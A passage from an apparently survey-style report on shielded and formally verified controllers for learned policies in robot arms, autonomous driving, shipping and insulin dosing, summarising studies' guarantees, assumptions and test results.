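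With too few trials, the ranges for slippery Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more trials, the reward approached that of a shield with exact probabilities. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned good rewards early on but frequently missed the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes.

Even a small system can require a lot of data. Trying five actions 20,000 times in each of the gridworld's 225 cells takes 22.5 million trials. This is practical in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot, and the simulator's probabilities would still have to match reality.

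*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* instead learns the probabilities while the agent trains, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs. A shield with exact probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with an average reward of 19.9. The adaptive shield, which had to learn them, was about as safe, at 4%, but its average reward was 8.3, less than half as much.

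One version of the shield uses ranges that are all correct with 90% confidence, but it needs more data and sometimes never becomes precise enough. The default version learns faster but has no such statistical guarantee. In both, 5% of training steps use a random action that bypasses the shield, because the shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the agent has tried too few times.

This shield also evaluates each step separately, so it does not limit the total risk of a run. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another, the default version's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, although the threshold was 5%. Often no action met the threshold, so the shield allowed the least risky ones.

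### Learning the equations of motion

Goodall's method is meant for continuous systems whose equations of motion are unknown. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates its own error. The estimated error is usually larger where there are few data. For each action the agent proposes, the shield follows these steps:

1. Predict the next state as an ellipsoid that should contain it with high probability.
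2. Predict further ellipsoids for a fixed number of steps, assuming that the backup controller takes over.
3. Allow the action if every ellipsoid is safe and the last one lies inside the invariant. Otherwise, use the backup controller's action.

The designer sets an allowed probability of failure for each step. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this was one in 10,000. The union bound then guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failure over 1,000 steps.

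This calculation depends on the model's error estimates. These estimates were unreliable early in training, and some violations occurred. By the end, Goodall observed none in any of the ten tasks.

The method also needs a backup controller and a known set of states in which that controller is safe. Finding these usually requires some knowledge of the equations that the method is supposed to do without. For Hopper, Goodall derived the backup controller from the simulator's behaviour near an upright posture. The shield then intervened at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward. Hopper is the largest system tested, but this result is little evidence of whether the method can make a learned policy for such a robot both safe and useful.

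Reusing data can also weaken a statistical guarantee. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate the states from which a system can stay safe for a given number of steps. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, with unknown weights. Their proof needs independent data for each step of the calculation. They regard a shield that is repeatedly updated with the same data as a practical template that needs a further argument before anyone can certify it.

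### When part of the state is hidden

The shields discussed so far receive the current state either exactly or with a small measurement error. Carr and colleagues consider agents whose observations may not distinguish between very different states. For instance, turning on a light is normally safe, but not if there is a gas leak that the agent cannot detect.

The shield keeps a list of every state the system could be in. After each action, it works out which states could follow and removes those that conflict with the new observation. It allows an action only if every list that could result leaves a safe way to continue. If any listed state includes a gas leak, for example, the shield stops the agent from flipping the light switch, because a spark would ignite the gas.

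Like the absolute shields described earlier, this shield needs a model that includes every transition that can happen, but not their probabilities. Extra transitions make it more cautious without making it unsafe. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen, since reaching the goal might otherwise depend on one that doesn't exist.

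Carr and colleagues also tried giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield. This helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices because it could not tell from the list where an action would lead.

Scaling is harder when the shield cannot observe the system's exact state, because it must then reason about sets of states the system might be in. A system with only 20 states has more than a million such sets. Many of them may never occur, and practical solvers can exploit this, but in the worst case computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the model.

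## What have verified controllers and shields delivered on robots?

A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and a person working beside it adds many more. That is far too many for the grid methods of the previous section. Researchers have still proved useful properties of such arms, mostly by choosing ones that the arm can always satisfy by stopping. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, and the hardware trials have been small.

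### Stopping before a person arrives

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put a shield around a learned six-joint arm that shares a table with a person. The learned policy chooses a new target position five times a second. The shield works much faster and repeats these steps every four milliseconds:

1. Plan the next short piece of movement towards the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
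2. Compute all the space that the person's body could occupy before the arm has stopped.
3. Compute all the space that the arm could occupy in the same time.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, carry out the next piece of movement. Otherwise, carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed this check.

The arm starts at rest, and the shield allows a movement only if there is a verified stop at the end of it. A safe stop is therefore always available, and the guarantee has no time limit. Enclosing the limbs and the arm's links in cylinders with rounded ends keeps the geometry simple enough that each check takes about half a millisecond.

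The proof assumes that no part of the person's body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an international standard on machinery. It also assumes that sensors locate the person to within a known error and that the robot arm follows its planned path exactly. At the limits Thumm and Althoff set, a joint moving at full speed needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop. A person's hand moving at 2 metres per second travels about 45 centimetres in that time, so the arm has to start braking well before the hand is close.

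The guarantee is that the arm is at rest before any contact. Nobody could guarantee that contact never happens, because a person can walk into a stationary arm, and an arm bolted to a table can't get out of the way. The proof rules out a blow from a moving arm, but people could still hurt themselves on a sharp tool.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield only in simulation, using a motion recording of one person walking up to the table and using a wrench. With randomly placed targets, the unshielded arm hit the person in about 20% of training episodes, and the shielded arm never did. Both arms ended up reaching the target about 65% of the time. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

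In a second task, the person blocked the shortest path to the target. Late in training, the unshielded arm still hit the person in about a quarter of episodes, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Since a collision ended the episode, the shield also gave the arm more chance to practise.

### Allowing gentle contact

Stopping for every possible contact makes close cooperation slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore proves instead that its SARA shield lets a moving arm touch a person only if the arm's kinetic energy is below the level that would injure the body part it could hit.

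That level depends on whether the body part can move away, because a robot arm that traps a hand against the table does more harm than one that pushes it aside. For an edged tool and a hand, the limit on kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed) is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. If the arm hits with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, as in one of the tests, its speed can be at most about 42 centimetres per second when the hand is free and 10 centimetres per second when it could be trapped.

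The shield uses reachability analysis to check whether the arm could trap a body part against a surface. It can rule this out if the gap between the arm and the nearest surface is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. Otherwise, it applies the stricter limit.

This proof has more assumptions than the earlier one. It requires a model of every surface that could trap a person, and it assumes that the person does not actively move into a painful contact. It also assumes that body parts move no faster than 1.6 metres per second, which differs from the earlier paper's figure although both come from the same standard. The injury limits are also uncertain, because those for sharp tools assume that human skin responds to impact like the skin of animal dewclaws.

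Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how much of its normal path the arm would have completed under different safety rules. These are the results for a blunt tool:

| Safety rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 metres of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 metres per second | 38.5% |
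| Stop just before contact becomes possible, as in 2022 | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, always assuming that the arm could trap someone | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy according to the type of contact | 92.6% |

The second rule comes from an industrial safety standard, but Thumm and colleagues do not consider it provably safe because even a light arm with a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed.

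### Switching to a verified backup

Both arm shields use the Simplex design, in which a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a simple, verified backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. The program-based shields described earlier work the same way.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, automated the step from a proof about such a design to the machine code that runs on the robot. Their example is a small wheeled robot that must not drive into obstacles. In the model, which they verified in KeYmaera X, the robot may drive at up to its maximum speed V only if

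d ≥ εV

where d is the distance to the obstacle and ε is the longest possible time until the next decision. With V at 25 centimetres per second and ε at 0.22 seconds, the robot needs at least 5.5 centimetres of free space. If it has less, it must stop. The model treats stopping as instantaneous, while the real robot rolls on for about 2.5 centimetres, so the software allows for this distance in its sensor readings.

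VeriPhy derives two monitors from the proof. The first checks whether the speed that the unverified controller proposes satisfies the condition above, and sets the speed to zero if it does not. The second, as in justified speculative control, checks whether the sensor readings fit the model. If they do not, it reports a violation and the guarantee no longer holds. This happens, for example, when an obstacle rushes towards the robot and the distance between them shrinks faster than the robot is moving.

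A proof about exact numbers may not hold for a computer that rounds them. VeriPhy therefore stores a lower and an upper bound for each number. If the bounds are too far apart to tell whether a proposed speed is safe, the robot stops. A verified compiler translates the program into machine code. Engineers still must trust the sensor and motor drivers, parts of the proof tools, and the barrier that keeps the unverified controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 follow-up on ground robots that drive between waypoints.

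A Simplex design can perform poorly if its backup is weak. In simulation, Goodall's shield had no safety violations on a second cart-pole task but earned an average reward of 31, while Constrained Policy Optimization, which has no backup, earned 152 and stayed safe in 98% of runs. Goodall concludes that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the invariant.

### When stopping is a poor backup

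A stopped arm can wait for a person to move away, but not for a stationary obstacle such as a box. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for arms that work among stationary obstacles. Before each movement, the shield samples 1,024 joint positions from the region the arm could move to next and checks each one for collisions in a physics simulator. It removes the parts of the region where collisions occur and samples again until a statistical test passes. It then shortens the proposed movement where necessary to keep the arm inside the remaining region.

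The shield guarantees with 99.5% confidence that collisions occur in at most 2% of the region's volume. This limits the chance of a collision to 2% only if the arm is equally likely to move to any point in the region. A learned policy may send the arm to the dangerous part more often, so the shield takes extra samples around the start and end of the intended movement. The method requires known obstacle positions and shapes.

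If the test does not pass after twelve rounds, the shield moves the arm towards the middle of the region it has found so far. The guarantee does not cover these movements, which made up about 4% of time steps in simulation. But when Beaudin and colleagues made the arm stop instead, it got stuck beside obstacles and its success rate fell from 66% to 44%.

Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 simulated episodes in which a robot arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. Without a shield, the arm succeeded 73% of the time and was in collision for 31% of time steps. With the X-Safe shield, it succeeded 66% of the time and was in collision for at most 0.04% of time steps. With RAIL, an earlier shield that relies on reachability analysis, it succeeded 53% of the time and was in collision for 0.8% of time steps. RAIL also has a formal guarantee, so the remaining collisions suggest that one of its assumptions,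 perhaps its simplified model of the arm, did not hold in the test.

### Results on physical robots

The three projects that tested a formal guarantee on hardware reported no violations while the shield was in use.

| Robot and test | Trials | Violations with shield | Cost to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schunk arm pressing on a force sensor (Thumm and colleagues) | 5 for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part | 0 | Not measured |
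| Schunk arm hitting a pendulum (Thumm and colleagues) | 5 for each pendulum weight | 0 | Not measured |
| Schunk arm working beside a person (Thumm and colleagues) | Number not given | None reported | Completed 93.7% of its normal path |
| GoPiGo3 wheeled robot approaching obstacles (Bohrer and colleagues) | Four speeds and two controllers, number of runs not given | None reported | Stopped about 3 cm from obstacles |
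| xArm7 moving objects past an obstacle (Beaudin and colleagues) | 25 | 0 | Success fell from 52% to 44%, average time rose from 54 to 97 seconds |
| The same arm, with the obstacle located by camera (Beaudin and colleagues) | 20 | 0 | Not given |

The Schunk arm's performance beside a real person closely matched the simulations. This helps answer one doubt about the simulations, which used recordings of people working next to a stationary arm. The rule of stopping before contact achieved only 55.9% on the same hardware.

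Thumm and colleagues entered the position of the body part by hand in the force tests, so these tests checked the energy limits but not whether the system can track a person. The pendulum tests measured the energy the arm passed on, which can be less than the energy it had. At higher speeds the readings were well below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the impact absorbed some of the energy.

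The wheeled robot's hardware test included a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The monitor overrode it about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. Bohrer and colleagues tried the more hostile cases, such as an obstacle that attacks the robot, only in simulation. The second monitor detected these cases, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the robot then avoided a collision.

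X-Safe clearly helped the xArm7, because the unshielded arm, which had been trained without an obstacle, hit something in all 25 runs. It is much less certain how safe the shielded arm is, since a system that collides in 11% of runs would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 25 without a collision. The fall in success from 52% to 44% amounts to two runs and could be chance. The extra time is a more reliable sign that the shield hurts performance. In the failed runs, the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the backup kept pushing it away.

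Legged robots are harder to verify because the way they move changes each time a foot touches or leaves the ground. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact reachability analysis is intractable for a whole-body model. Proofs about simplified models can fail when an unmodelled part of the robot touches something. It is also very hard to work out which states a walking robot can recover from.

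Shirwatkar and colleagues' shield for the four-legged Unitree Go2 has no safety guarantee. It simulates the next few footsteps and searches for safer ones if it predicts a collision. All the hardware runs succeeded, but the paper does not give the number of runs. In simulation, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode, mostly because a leg hit something on its way to a safe foothold. Doubling the rounds of search from three to six increased contact from about 29 time steps to 46 in one version, because the robot kept walking while its plan went out of date.

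### Checking the robot's decision logic

The shields above check individual movements. A robot also needs logic that decides what to do next, such as whether to continue a delivery or land and recharge. Engineers often write this logic as a behaviour tree, which is different from the decision trees discussed earlier. The leaves of a behaviour tree check conditions or carry out actions, and the inner nodes determine their order. For example, a sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, while a selector tries them until one succeeds. The robot runs through the tree again at every clock tick.

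*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a behaviour tree and a model of its environment into a form that the existing verifier nuXmv can check. Users can check whether something holds in every reachable state, whether every run eventually reaches a goal, or whether the goal always remains possible. The answers to the last two questions can differ, as they do for the hovering delivery drone described earlier.

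BehaVerify gets most of its speedup from treating each tick as one step, instead of using a separate step for every node visited. On an artificial benchmark with 2,055 nodes, it checked one property in 2.2 seconds and another, written in a different logic, in 154 seconds. With a separate step for every node, the first check took 53 seconds for 263 nodes and exceeded the five-minute limit for 519. The number of variables and the values they can take still limit what the tool can check.

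BehaVerify also found a fault in a recreation of a published drone controller. The drone was supposed to land whenever its battery became critical. But if it was already responding to a low battery, its behavior tree resumed that response at the next tick and skipped the check for a critical battery, so the drone did not land. The original specification did not include this requirement.

Serbinowska and colleagues have run verified behavior trees on quadcopters and underwater vehicles, but they give no trial counts or failure rates. Their proof also covers less of the running system than VeriPhy's, because it applies to the nuXmv model, while the robot runs Python code that the tool generates from the same description. The developers test whether the model and the code agree.

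Some leaves of a tree can be neural networks. In one example, a network steers a simulated drone across a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the positions of the drone and its goal, so there are only 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and stores the outputs in a table, so nuXmv does not have to analyse the network itself.

Serbinowska and colleagues trained two such networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. BehaVerify proved that neither would ever fly the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the drone always eventually reaches a reachable goal with the perfect network, but not with the other. With that network, the drone could reach a position where the network's output was to stay put, and because nothing had changed by the next tick, it stayed there forever. One wrong answer in 2,000 was enough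 to break this liveness property, though not the safety property. Testing the network's answers one at a time would not show which mistakes have this effect, because that depends on what the drone does next.

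## What have they delivered in autonomous driving?

The shielded robot arms could always make themselves safe by stopping, but another driver may run into a car that stops in a busy lane. Any safety proof for driving therefore depends on assumptions that someone has to choose about what other drivers will do.

### A safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, made these assumptions explicit in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly".

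The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The gap follows from three distances:

1. The rear car starts at speed v and accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ. It covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then brakes at rate b and covers another (v + aρ)²/(2b) before it stops.
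3. The front car starts at speed u, brakes at rate B and covers u²/(2B).

The minimum gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

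Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of one second, accelerates at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 21.5 metres before it brakes and 66.1 metres while braking. The required gap then depends on how hard the front car can brake:

| Assumed braking of the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 54.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
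| No limit | 87.6 m |

If an engineer assumes the front car will brake at 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the proof is still correct but the gap is 8.3 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 29 km/h. Wrong parameters can undermine a proof in any field, but they are especially hard to avoid in driving because a car has no way to determine how hard the car ahead can brake.

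Assuming that the car ahead has very strong brakes avoids this error but leads to very long gaps. With no limit on the assumed braking, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, which could differ between human and robot drivers and between dry and icy roads. A faster response also shortens the gap, from 62.6 metres to 43.2 metres if the rear car responds in half a second.

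Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the rule for following distance in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the train shields. Their inductive invariant is that the rear car can always stop before the point where the front car would stop. They also proved that the formula gives the smallest safe gap, because with any shorter gap, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. They proved the same two results for cars driving towards each other in one lane.

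Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement, including lane changes, for future work. Their proofs for a single lane rely on cars having to stop before they reverse direction, but a car can switch from drifting left to drifting right without stopping. Their model also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to solve.

### Why the promise is about causing collisions

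RSS does not guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway may be surrounded by other cars and have nowhere to go if one swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the only way to rule out such situations is to leave the car in the parking lot.

They promise instead that the car will never cause a collision. If the gap to the car ahead becomes too short, the car must brake at the required rate once its response time is over. If it does, it will not hit the car ahead, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no collisions.

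This promise requires a definition of blame, and obvious definitions can be wrong. The rear driver is usually at fault in a rear-end collision, but not if the front car rolls backwards down a hill. A passenger may also care more about surviving a crash than about who caused it. RSS partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can without causing another.

### Turning traffic law into logic

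Traffic laws often specify what a driver must do, when, and for how long. Temporal logic can express these rules by adding a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually", and "p U q" means that p must hold until q does.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, used temporal logic to write down the international rules for avoiding collisions between ships. When two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way and the other must keep its course and speed. They write the second duty as:

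G(keep → (no turning U not keep))

In words, whenever a ship has the duty to keep its course, it must not turn until that duty ends.

The law often leaves quantities open, so Krasowski and Althoff had to choose numbers. In two cases they found nothing definite enough to formalize.

| What the law addresses | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Ships on a collision course | They would collide within seven minutes if neither changed course or speed |
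| A turn that other ships can recognize | At least 20 degrees |
| Giving way in good time | Manoeuvre within 130 seconds and be off the collision course within 200 |
| Minimizing risk in an emergency | None |
| Encounters between three or more ships | None |

The law does not define how to measure risk in an emergency, so there was no precise property to prove about the emergency manoeuvre. With three ships, the rules can conflict, since a ship may have to keep its course for one neighbour and turn away from another. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that regulators need to extend the rules before anyone can verify compliance in such cases.

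RSS avoids this kind of contradiction by design. Each nearby car only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change, such as also requiring a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Road law also has vague terms, such as the "reasonable care" that drivers owe others, which courts interpret case by case. RSS offers one interpretation, but *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that nobody can derive the logical consequences of its rules because they are written as equations of motion and not in formal logic. The paper therefore restates them in deontic logic, which deals with obligations and permissions. Under the restated rules, a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively.

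### A learned policy that follows the law at sea

Krasowski and Althoff used their formal rules to build a pre-shield for a learned policy that steers a simulated container ship. At each step, the shield determines which of four situations applies:

- No rule applies: the policy may choose any normal action.
- The ship must keep its course: the shield allows only that.
- The ship must give way: the shield searches for manoeuvres that turn far enough in the right direction and end the collision course, and the policy picks one.
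- A collision may be imminent: an emergency controller takes over.

The shield detects emergencies with set-based prediction, a method from road traffic. It computes every position that the other ship could reach within limits on its speed and acceleration, whether or not that ship obeys the law. Even an acceleration of 0.045 m/s², the limit in this study, could put a ship about 730 metres from its expected position after three minutes. If the area the other ship could reach overlaps with the shielded ship's path over the next three minutes, the emergency controller takes over.

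Krasowski and Althoff trained ten policies with the shield and twenty without it. Of the twenty, the table includes only the ten rewarded for following the rules. The constructed encounters were designed to be dangerous. The recorded ones came from a month of traffic off the US coast.

| Encounters | Use of the shield | Reached the goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
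| Constructed | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Constructed | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Constructed | During and after training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded | None | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Recorded | Added after training | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Recorded | During and after training | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

The proof covers compliance with the formal rules. The shielded policies had no collisions in the tests, but this is not proven to hold in general, because nobody has verified the emergency controller, which was in charge about 6% of the time in the constructed encounters. The recorded encounters are weak evidence that the shield prevents collisions, because there were only 49 of them and the unshielded policies collided in only about two of 490 runs.

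In the constructed encounters, adding a shield to an already trained policy cut the success rate by almost half, probably because the shield steered ships into situations that were rare in training. The success rate fell by only about four percentage points for policies trained with the shield.

All of this applies to two motorized ships on the open sea, with no obstacles and exact knowledge of the other ship's position and speed. Someone also has to tune the numbers in the rules by hand. If those numbers make the shield recognize an encounter too late, for example, an emergency may begin before the ship has finished giving way.

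### Turning left at an intersection

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, where another car, a pedestrian or both might cross its path. The specification is "no collision until the goal", and the shield allows an action only if the car could still meet that specification with a probability above 99.99%. If no action qualifies, the shield picks the safest one.

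To compute these probabilities, Bouton and colleagues divided positions into two-metre steps and also divided speeds into steps. This gave 204 states for the learner's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. They solved the problem separately for the other car and the pedestrian, rather than for all the combinations at once, and allowed only actions that were acceptable in both solutions.

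Each scenario was simulated 10,000 times. The table shows the collision rate, followed by the average number of time steps needed to complete the turn.

| Controller | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 | 2.18%, 27 | 3.62%, 42 |
| Learned, no shield | 0.63%, 23 | 0.20%, 15 | 0.96%, 22 |
| Learned, with shield | 0%, 17 | 0%, 22 | 0%, 28 |
| Random actions, with shield | 0%, 77 | 0%, 76 | 0%, 87 |

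Even random actions never led to a collision with the shield on, so the shield provided the safety and learning mainly made the car faster. In the scenario with both road users, the shielded policy earned about as much reward in training as the unshielded one.

Bouton and colleagues also tried to make the unshielded policy safer by increasing the penalty for a collision. With a penalty five times the reward for completing the turn, the car stayed where it was. No setting they tried made the unshielded policy both as fast and as safe as the shielded one.

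The results are less conclusive about the 99.99% figure. A policy that crashes on average once in 10,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a crash. The shield also checks each action separately, so the permitted risks can add up across actions, as they do in other probabilistic shields. And when a car and a pedestrian are both present, an action may leave a way to avoid each but no way to avoid both.

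The model also assumes that the car has information about which way everyone else intends to go, and that other drivers follow a simple rule with some random variation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues more broadly that guarantees for safe learning usually rely on idealized models, which are hard to adapt to the randomness and many variables of real systems.

### Changing lanes on a highway

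A car changing lanes has to account for vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes. Set-based prediction computes the area each vehicle could occupy over the next few seconds, and the shield allows the lane change only if the car's own path avoids all of these areas. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff applied this method to a learned lane-change policy in 2020, according to Krasowski and Althoff's survey of earlier work.

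The areas that other cars could occupy grow quickly with time. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² is 4 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed after one second, and 16 metres behind after two. If the shield predicts too far ahead, these areas may fill the road and leave no permitted lane change.

Some highway systems use safety rules that have not been proven sufficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) trained a policy for a three-lane highway with up to six nearby vehicles. A hand-written rule replaced the policy's action whenever a gap became too short. A second network predicted future traffic, and the policy lost reward during training if the prediction included a collision or near miss.

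In 3,000 test runs, the policy trained with these predictions had far fewer collisions than the one with only the hand-written rule. It still had some, and they became more frequent in heavier traffic. Baheri and colleagues argue that fixed rules such as RSS cannot cope with all unexpected driver behavior, but they tested a simpler hand-written rule, not RSS.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 11 small networks for tasks such as keeping or changing lanes, and a rule based on the safe distance decides which of them are active. This is meant to avoid the abrupt movements that can occur when a car switches between a learned policy and a very different backup controller. A small state diagram tracks the stage of each manoeuvre and sets the reward accordingly.

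Yan and colleagues report that their system was substantially safer and more efficient than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic. Their safe distance is less cautious than RSS's because it assumes that the rear car brakes as hard as it can and does not accelerate during its response time. If both cars in the earlier example could brake at 8 m/s², these assumptions would reduce the gap from 62.6 to 20 metres. The shorter gap may be reasonable on a dry road, but it would be too short if the rear car's brakes or tyres performed worse than expected.

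The simulator also gives the car the exact position and speed of every other vehicle. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if a camera missed a vehicle or measured its speed incorrectly.

### The evidence for driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, supports its safety claims mainly with crash statistics. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company calculated its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Waymo describes this as an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The percentage reduction was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

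TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports similar findings from an independent study. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These figures measure what happened on the road and are not proofs about Waymo's software. Their advantage over the formal results and the simulated studies above is that they cover the whole system, including its sensors, and the behaviour of real drivers.

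In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued against relying on mileage to show that a self-driving car is safe. They estimated that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, so showing that a car is equally safe would take more than 30 million miles, and showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion. They also argued that the miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software, and that easy miles on empty roads are weak evidence of safety.

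Waymo has now driven about nine times the smaller distance but less than 1% of the larger one. Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so Waymo's data can support a comparison with human drivers on injuries long before they could establish an extremely low death rate.

A good average can also hide a recurring problem in one setting. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

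Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo stopped freeway service in all five areas where it was available. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. In June, Waymo filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones.

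Nobody was hit in the November closure, so crash statistics did not capture the danger. A proof of safe following distance would not have addressed it either, since a car can enter a closed lane without getting too close to the vehicle ahead. The safety property "never enter a closed lane" is easy to specify, but a shield can enforce it only if the car recognizes that the lane is closed. Before lifting the ban, the department wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

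## What have they delivered in medical dosing?

Like a shielded robot arm, an insulin pump can stop, but the insulin it has already delivered keeps working for hours and cannot be removed. Stopping for too long is also dangerous, because a person with type 1 diabetes produces no insulin and cannot live without it.

Insulin lets the body take up glucose from the blood. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated system in which a sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates an insulin dose every five minutes, and a pump delivers it. The goal is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Lower levels can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death within hours, while higher levels damage blood vessels over the long term. A shield therefore has to guard against both low and high glucose, and guarding against one tends to increase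 the risk of the other.

### Why the current reading is not enough

Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 150. If no earlier insulin is still active, one more unit should bring the level down to a healthy 100. If two units from lunch are still active, the level is already heading for 50, and another dose would lower it further.

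The glucose reading is the same in both cases, so a rule that blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 would allow the extra dose in both. It would block insulin only after the harm was under way. Active insulin matters here as the rod's speed did for the pendulum, so a shield has to track it and predict future glucose.

Glucose is difficult to predict, partly because the timing and size of meals are unknown. Sensitivity to insulin also differs between people and changes in the same person over a day, and exercise can lower glucose without any insulin. Eating sugar treats low glucose but can push it too high.

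### Controllers that trained on one patient

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether learned controllers stay safe with patients they were not trained on. Their simulator has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It models type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 diabetes with and without one. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. The simulator builds on a family of simulators that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical tests, with some changes, such as faster carbohydrate absorption in type 1.

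Every five minutes, the policy can recommend an extra dose of insulin, a meal or both. The background supply of insulin is fixed. The simulator itself rejects any extra dose when the glucose reading is below 70 or the last dose was too recent. It also gives the policy the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which makes the task easier than one with unannounced meals.

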